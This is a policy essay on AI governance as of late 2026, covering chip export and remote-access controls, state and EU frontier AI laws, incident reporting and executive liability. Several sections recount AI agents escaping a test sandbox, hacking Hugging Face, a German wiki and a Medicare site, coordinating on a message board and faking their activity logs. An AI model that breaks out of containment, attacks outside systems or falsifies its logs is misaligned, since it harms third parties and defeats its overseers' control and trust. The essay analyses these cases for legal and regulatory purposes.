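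Cloud companies also have to find out who their customers really are. Banks have long had to ask who owns a company before opening an account, and the Commerce Department proposed similar checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. A determined developer can still hire a front company, as the alleged smugglers did. A cloud company that feared a large fine might also be too cautious and refuse every Chinese customer, including the hospital, just as some banks avoid whole countries because of sanctions.

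### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains about reports that Chinese developers were renting such chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of them from domestic suppliers or rented remotely.

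The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence, and one that already had such a customer must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving it. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, to try to spare harmless users.

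Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

With that many chips, the hypothetical training run would take 21 years. A customer might try to rent 760 chips in each of many data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked and share work, but officials would still have to discover the link.

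BIS can't send police to a data centre in Malaysia, so its main threat against the owner is to cut off its supply of chips. That should work on a company that wants to keep expanding, but less well on one that has all the chips it needs or can buy Chinese ones instead. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives Malaysia's government a reason to supervise its data centres. Import restrictions would also affect Malaysian exporters that have nothing to do with AI chips.

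The exemption for American buyers may be another weak point. Some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States have leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim of CNAS argue in a commentary that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. If a Chinese developer began a dangerous run on rented chips, an American cloud company could stop it that day, whereas nobody outside China could stop a run on chips the developer owned. Pushing developers away from renting may also increase demand for smuggled chips.

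### Checking where the chips are

CNAS also recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip isn't in China. In one version, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a computer in Singapore receives the answer within four thousandths of a second of sending the number, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away, and China is much further.

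The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed this test at once, because a sticker can't produce a signature. But the test can only confirm a chip's location when the chip responds. Smugglers can disconnect a chip, and inspectors would then know which buyer had lost it but not where it went. Inspectors would have to treat a missing response as a breach, even though some chips would fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as a broken machine or a secure network. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help locate chips, but Nvidia introduced it as an optional service, which smugglers are unlikely to use.

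Inspectors on site can do more, such as switching machines on, comparing serial numbers with sales records and reading the electricity meter, which would expose a hall full of replicas because they would use almost no power. A permanent inspector, like those at American reactors, would also notice if anyone removed the machines. This would be practical for the few hundred largest data centres but not for every room with a few dozen chips. Owners would probably resist because outsiders might steal their customers' models.

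### When controlling chips is not enough

All of these methods depend on a dangerous model requiring a large number of chips in places an enforcer can watch. Better algorithms are reducing that number. If they halve it every eight months, roughly the pace of the past decade, a result that takes 58,500 chips today will take fewer than 760 in a little over four years. BIS could keep lowering its threshold, but each cut would cover more universities and small companies with no interest in dangerous models.

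Developers are also learning to train a single model in several places at once. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on about 100 chips spread over three continents. The hypothetical run would need roughly 3,000 times as much computation, and training across distant sites is still slower than training in one building. Even so, a developer that could divide its run among fifty small sites would be much harder to find, and no single compute holder could stop it.

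Government-owned chips present a more basic problem. The cloud company in country B can refuse the developer because B's law protects it if it does. If B's army owned the data centre, or B's government had ordered the run, nobody there would be free to refuse. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with their own governments' weapons programmes. China is also making more of its own chips, and the United States can't cut off that supply. Treaties that limit chips would have to deal with governments directly.

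### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

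The Chinese draft uses the American method. It places the duty on exporters at home, whom the government can punish more easily than the foreigners affected by the rules. But the American rule restricts the remote use of chips, while the Chinese draft lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft does cover some models, whereas BIS's November rule removed an American control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

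The Chinese draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. That is sensible, because no exporter can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But the controls would therefore not cover a dangerous model that a Chinese company had already released openly.

If China adopts the draft, companies in other countries will increasingly have to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments. A data centre in Malaysia could need American permission to buy its chips, and a Chinese developer would need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model there.

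## Whom do today's AI laws bind and punish?

Export controls bind the companies that sell or hold AI chips. The first laws on advanced AI models bind the companies that develop them, and nearly all the penalties fall on those companies. These model laws require developers to publish safety plans, assess risks or report accidents, but none forbids a large training run. Most use a compute threshold only to decide which developers have these duties.

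### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and classes them as *large* frontier developers if they and their affiliates have combined annual revenue over $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

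New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then amended it to resemble SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), Illinois enacted a third law in mid-2026, based on the other two.

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", who must assess, reduce and report on the risks. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations in training, and officials can add smaller models whose capabilities worry them. China's main rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, whatever the model's size.

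| Rules | Who has the duty | Trigger | Enforcer | Largest fine | Can employees be fined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
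| EU AI Act | The developer | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| China, Interim Measures and Cybersecurity Law | The company offering the service | Offering it to the public | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | Yes, up to 1 million yuan |

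The hypothetical training run, at 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day, would pass the European threshold on day 5 and the Californian one on day 50. If the company meant to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission no later than two weeks after day 5.

China is the exception in the last column. The Interim Measures refer to other laws for most penalties. One of these, the Cybersecurity Law, lets officials fine both the company and the managers directly responsible for a breach. The amounts in the table apply only to the most serious breaches, such as one that disables critical infrastructure. Officials can also suspend the service.

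SB 53 gives some developers duties but no fine for breaking them. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report serious incidents, but O'Melveny describes the $1 million penalty as one for large developers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025, had no product to sell at the time. If such a company trained a model above the law's threshold, its duty to report would be like the states' duty to pay Congress under the Articles of Confederation, which Congress could not enforce. California could perhaps still sue the company under a more general law.

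### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's elections, though the Democrats who will control both chambers from January may pass a federal standard.

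Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress could bar California from regulating AI developers but could not order California's officials to enforce a federal law against them. A federal standard would therefore need its own enforcers. Until a federal standard exists, the three states may in effect set the national rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

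### Regulating the company instead of the model

Whether a company is covered depends on its model in Europe, its service in China, and both its model and its size in California and New York. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that coverage should depend on the company itself. For example, a law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development.

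One reason is that the computing power used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was roughly

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar objection to SB 53 and adds that a fixed threshold will keep covering older and less efficient models.

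Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that many risks arise from how a company works rather than from any single model. A company may guard its files badly, or let an untested model do its research. Bank regulators similarly supervise a whole bank because they could not judge its safety loan by loan. Rules on particular uses of AI would not solve this problem, because they would bind thousands of hospitals and lenders that cannot change the model and would not apply to a model that only its developer has used.

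A spending threshold would exempt small companies, which is an advantage only if those companies are harmless. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, objecting that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). A legislature could meet this objection by covering any company that exceeds either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. California instead requires a developer to exceed both of its thresholds before it can be fined.

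Companies might also split themselves up to stay below a limit. SB 53 partly prevents this by adding affiliates' revenue together, but it would not stop independent companies from sharing the work. A rule on the developer can do little about a model already released for anyone to download, because other people control the copies.

Ball has since joined OpenAI. His proposal would put most of the burden on companies like OpenAI, so it does not obviously serve his employer.

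### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI showed how much can go wrong before a company releases a model. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It confined the models to a *sandbox*, an isolated system whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages.

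The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. According to KQED, they used the flaw to break into one computer after another on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might store the answers to their test. They broke into its servers using stolen credentials and other methods, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

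Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose they were. Five days later, OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents. METR, an independent research group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local reports that METR had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or response were adequate.

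### An incident that nobody had to report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to evade control or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the incident show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

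KQED says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. But the official gave the state's view before that report appeared, and a developer could still dispute the last condition, because one break-in that injured nobody falls far short of a catastrophe.

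The narrow definition was partly a political compromise. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators amending SB 53 made concessions by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI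 has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

China's Interim Measures have a similar exemption for companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer's most capable model is often one it has not yet released, so a law that applies only after release won't cover some of the most dangerous work. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would help because a company would have the same duties before and after release.

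### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack, and answered the subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI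 for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The suit relies on two laws much older than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices and does not require proof of intent to deceive. The other is public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community even if no specific rule forbids it. California cities and counties used it against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019.

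OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and says it has strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

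Bonta wants a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts. If it counted 80 escapes, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted a million Californian customers whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted very large counts before. In 2022 a Californian appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge counted well over 100,000 violations.

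Bonta also wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could do more than a fine, as outside administration did at the nuclear fuel plant in Lingen. But a judge would first have to decide how to test a hacking model safely, which OpenAI's own engineers evidently did not know in July.

The defendant is the company, but in June Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over consumer harm.

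### Australia's plans

Australia may go further and make some failures of this kind a crime. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November the government confirmed that it would legislate binding safety standards for frontier AI, and the next day it emerged that ministers were considering a new criminal offence.

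According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, a new regulator would enforce the standards and could impose significant penalties. Developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development, let outsiders evaluate their models and report incidents to the government quickly. A duty that applies during development would cover a model like the one OpenAI never released.

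A company would commit the criminal offence of "failure to prevent" if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Since 2024 Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors knew of the bribe, and the company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

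Ordinary criminal law is hard to apply to a break-in by an AI agent. Hacking laws generally punish people who intend to enter a computer without permission, and a company is usually guilty only through its employees. If no employee intended the break-in, prosecutors may have no crime to attribute to the company. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to rule out a defence that he compared to arguing that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

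Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the plans but expected prosecutors to struggle to prove fault and show that a harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability should become easier to show as incidents accumulate, because developers can no longer plausibly claim they never imagined an escape from a sandbox. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties would be more useful. He compares the plan to workplace safety law, which has civil penalties for unreasonable conduct and criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety.

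The government has not settled the details of either proposal, including whether any criminal penalty would fall on individuals.

### What the enforcers have done so far

There is little evidence yet on how well these laws work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of California's Assembly, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

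*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. More than a year after Newsom signed the law, the report still treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. The writers have close ties to those they discuss, as one has since joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports and another has joined the developer Anthropic.

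AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable, because a legislature that had prescribed a sandbox design in 2025 would probably have got it wrong. But a law meant to inform the government has to cover the incidents the government most needs to know about. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, and the public knows about it mainly from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI chose to let in.

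Lower reporting thresholds would create a different problem, because officials would receive more reports than they could investigate. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an estimate of tens of thousands of incidents of misbehaving AI at the leading developers. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most incidents, urgent reports for only the most severe, and powers to demand more detail.

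The EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, it began asking companies how they were complying, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who was interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement as too weak. Detection is also poor. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May, outside researchers discovered it before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

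OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company in its position may prefer clear reporting rules to being sued by an attorney general under nuisance law.

### Could the fines matter?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, or $38,000 a minute. At that rate, it would earn enough to cover California's maximum fine of $1 million in 26 minutes, the largest Chinese fine in the table in about 37 minutes, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in about 79 minutes. The European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue.

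A $1 million fine would not deter a company that expected to make $5 billion from a dangerous model, even if it were certain to pay. But a fine for failing to report should be compared with what the company saves by not reporting. Writing a quarterly summary costs far less than $1 million, so California's fine is probably large enough to make companies file routine reports.

A developer can gain more by hiding an embarrassing accident. Suppose that hiding it would save the developer $50 million in lost business, and that the state has a one-in-four chance of finding out. The fine would have to be at least $200 million for the expected penalty to match the gain. The European maximum is high enough for a company of OpenAI's size, but the Californian one is not, and neither was the $10 million that legislators first proposed. California's limit applies to each violation, so if OpenAI had illegally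 failed to report 80 incidents, it could owe $80 million, about a day and a half of revenue.

The European Commission's power to restrict a general-purpose model, or to order its developer to withdraw it from the EU market, may be a stronger penalty than any fine in these laws. The developer could lose its European customers for as long as the order lasted. But many European businesses now depend on these models, so the Commission would face the same problem that American officials had with ZTE. A developer also cannot withdraw a model that is still inside the company, as OpenAI's was in July.

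## Should AI researchers and executives be personally liable?

A chief executive who breaks the Californian, New York or European rules on frontier AI can leave the company to pay the fine. Legislators could change this with four kinds of measure, which differ in what they forbid and in what a prosecutor or regulator must prove about a person's state of mind. The last column of the table applies each measure to the invented case, in which a chief executive in country A approved a forbidden training run and forty engineers carried it out.

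| Measure | Forbidden act | State of mind to prove | Who is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability for executives | Ordering the run, or failing to prevent it | Anything from knowledge to nothing, depending on the law | The chief executive |
| Liability for false statements | Misleading the regulator about the run | Usually knowledge that the statement is false | Whoever knowingly signed a false notification, and nobody if the company filed nothing |
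| Professional licences | Doing or approving such work without a licence, or breaking professional rules | Often nothing for the first, carelessness for the second | The chief executive and any engineer whose job needs a licence |
| Research bans | Doing a forbidden kind of research, or any AI research if the person is banned | Usually knowledge of what the work is | All forty engineers if the work is banned, or only those banned by name |

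People act *knowingly* if they are aware of the facts that make an act illegal, and *recklessly* if they see a serious risk and take it anyway. They act *negligently* if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Under *strict liability*, their state of mind doesn't matter. The chief executive, who knew the size of the training run, would be guilty under any of these standards. An engineer who wrote one piece of software and never learned the size would not be guilty under a law that requires knowledge, but might be under one that punishes negligence.

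### Hacking without a hacker

American senators took up personal liability in autumn 2026 because of hacks by AI agents. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google reported similar incidents. No one at these companies had told the models to hack anything.

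The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer knowing that they have no permission. Parts of it punish reckless damage, but only after an intentional break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the July attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would still not bring charges under the present law. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau would pursue only people who built a model to commit a crime.

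Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, thinks that only the first company to have such an accident could claim ignorance, and that later ones must have known what their models could do. This argument shows recklessness more convincingly than knowledge, because a company can know that models sometimes break out without knowing that a particular test will end in a break-in.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to change the standard. The bill, as described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), would make people who operate an AI agent criminally and civilly liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. The federal and state attorneys general could all prosecute.

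An Australian case shows how the two standards differ. A man told his AI agent to find him a place in a gym class that was already full. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservations and took another customer's place. The man would probably be innocent under the bill, since he had no reason to expect a break-in. The developer would have a harder time defending itself, because leading developers test how well their models hack and can hardly deny knowing the risk. A trial would be about whether the developer's precautions were reasonable.

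Murphy said executives could go to jail. However, the reported terms put the duties on "developers" and "operators", so a prosecutor would still have to tie a particular executive to the offence. The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill about civil claims, defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI product, according to the text on congress.wiki. Read literally, that definition could let a victim sue an engineer. Other proposals apply to companies. Forkast reports that Florida's attorney general wants to treat companies somewhat like human accomplices when an AI system they control takes part in a crime. Another Senate draft would make developers show the commerce secretary that they are taking reasonable care (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)).

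The Hawley–Murphy bill faces opposition. Most Republicans at the hearing worried more about competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before, President Trump had announced safety commitments by AI executives, which he called "morally binding". The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Even if the bill passed, it would not affect the invented training run, which involves no hacking.

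### What should executives go to prison for?

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues for punishing AI leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Tsetis co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, and he says personal liability made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would burden companies he partly owns, though he also expects it to win them customers' trust.

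A court could judge some of this conduct much more easily than the rest. Hiding an incident leaves evidence in emails and logs. It is harder to judge whether an executive spent too little on safety research, because nobody knows how much a company ought to spend. It is also harder to judge whether an executive should have acted on a particular warning, because a safety team that issues fifty warnings a year will be wrong about some of them.

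The economist Dean Baker thinks existing criminal law is enough. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) says managers of AI companies should face prosecution for criminal negligence if, for example, a model disrupts a city's traffic lights and people die. He expects little from Trump's Justice Department and relies on state prosecutors to bring such cases.

His comparison with drunk driving supports his argument less than it seems to, because courts can convict a driver for exceeding a blood-alcohol limit even if he has hit nobody. But Baker's traffic case requires a disaster first, and a jury must then decide how a careful company would have tested its model.

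### Convicting executives without proving intent

American food and drug law already allows courts to convict executives of offences they did not intend or even know about. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year. They wrote to Park, but still found rodents when they returned to Baltimore in March 1972. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

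In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction and held that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. This *responsible corporate officer* doctrine covers dietary supplements, which may be why Tsetis lost sleep.

Most penalties under the doctrine have been light, because a first offence without intent carries at most a year in prison. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which had misleadingly marketed the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty and paid $34.5 million between them, but none went to prison. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, sickening at least 1,900 people, were each sentenced to three months in prison.

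A similar law on AI would make the chief executive in the invented case liable even if an engineer had secretly enlarged the run, unless the chief executive could not have stopped it. But courts and legislators accept convictions without proof of fault largely because the sentences are short, and an executive who stands to make $100 million from a forbidden run might well risk three months in prison. A legislature could therefore create two offences, with a short sentence for failing to prevent a forbidden run and a long sentence for knowingly ordering one.

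### Naming the responsible manager in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, who could say that a failure was somebody else's job. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each bank to give its regulators a written statement of what every senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Managers may not insure themselves against the fines.

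In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not properly checking that a supplier was ready. His fine was far smaller than the bank's, but the case shows that regulators can penalize an individual manager for his part in a large technical failure.

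Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. No court convicted anyone of it in the first nine years. A prosecutor would have to show that the banker knew the decision might bring down the bank, that the decision fell far below a reasonable standard, and that it caused the failure.

An AI regulator could require similar written statements at little cost. If it had a document naming the person who approves training runs, that person could not later blame a committee.

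### Does the threat change what executives do?

The best evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New laws then protected married women's property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so some bankers had less to lose than others. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared the two groups and found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s.

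Those bankers lost money when their bank failed, without anyone having to prove fault. Modern executives face a much less certain penalty. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their company's accounts, and they face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify false ones. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies then manipulated their accounts less through bookkeeping and more through business decisions that improved the figures, such as cutting research spending. They also found that chief executives' pay came to depend less on performance and that companies invested less in risky projects. Other reforms took effect at the same time, so certification may not explain all of these changes.

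An AI executive who was personally liable for training runs above 10²⁶ operations might approve several runs just below that limit instead. Liability might also make executives more reluctant to take risks, which is a drawback in most industries but might be welcome in AI development.

The British evidence is weaker. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 per cent of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Firms also complained of paperwork, and in 2025 the government said it wanted to halve the burden.

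### California's perjury clause

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally required developers to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were following the bill's safety rules. In California, perjury means knowingly making an important false statement, and carries up to four years in prison.

Opponents of California's SB 1047, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse a model. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that honest mistakes are not perjury. He was right about the law, but the fear of prison had become one of the main arguments against the bill. In August 2024 he replaced the criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, complaining that opponents had misrepresented them. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill the next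 month. Its successor, SB 53, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only the company can be fined for them.

A false-statement law is easier for a court to apply than most of the alternatives, because a judge can compare what someone signed with what they knew, without deciding how dangerous the model was. If the chief executive in the invented case had told A's regulator that the run would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the cloud company's records would help prove the lie. But executives can often avoid knowing the truth. Five former finance chiefs of the American company HealthSouth pleaded guilty to accounting fraud, and several testified that the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had been involved. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of all charges, including false certification. A company could also say nothing, so legislators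 would need to create a separate duty to notify the regulator and require a named person to sign.

### Licensing and banning people

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has proposed that AI engineers should need a licence and owe professional duties, as doctors do. An engineer could then refuse an unsafe order by pointing out that obeying it would end their career.

Licensing boards can act when criminal courts do not. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. No prosecutor charged the engineers, but Missouri took away the licences of the two responsible for the design.

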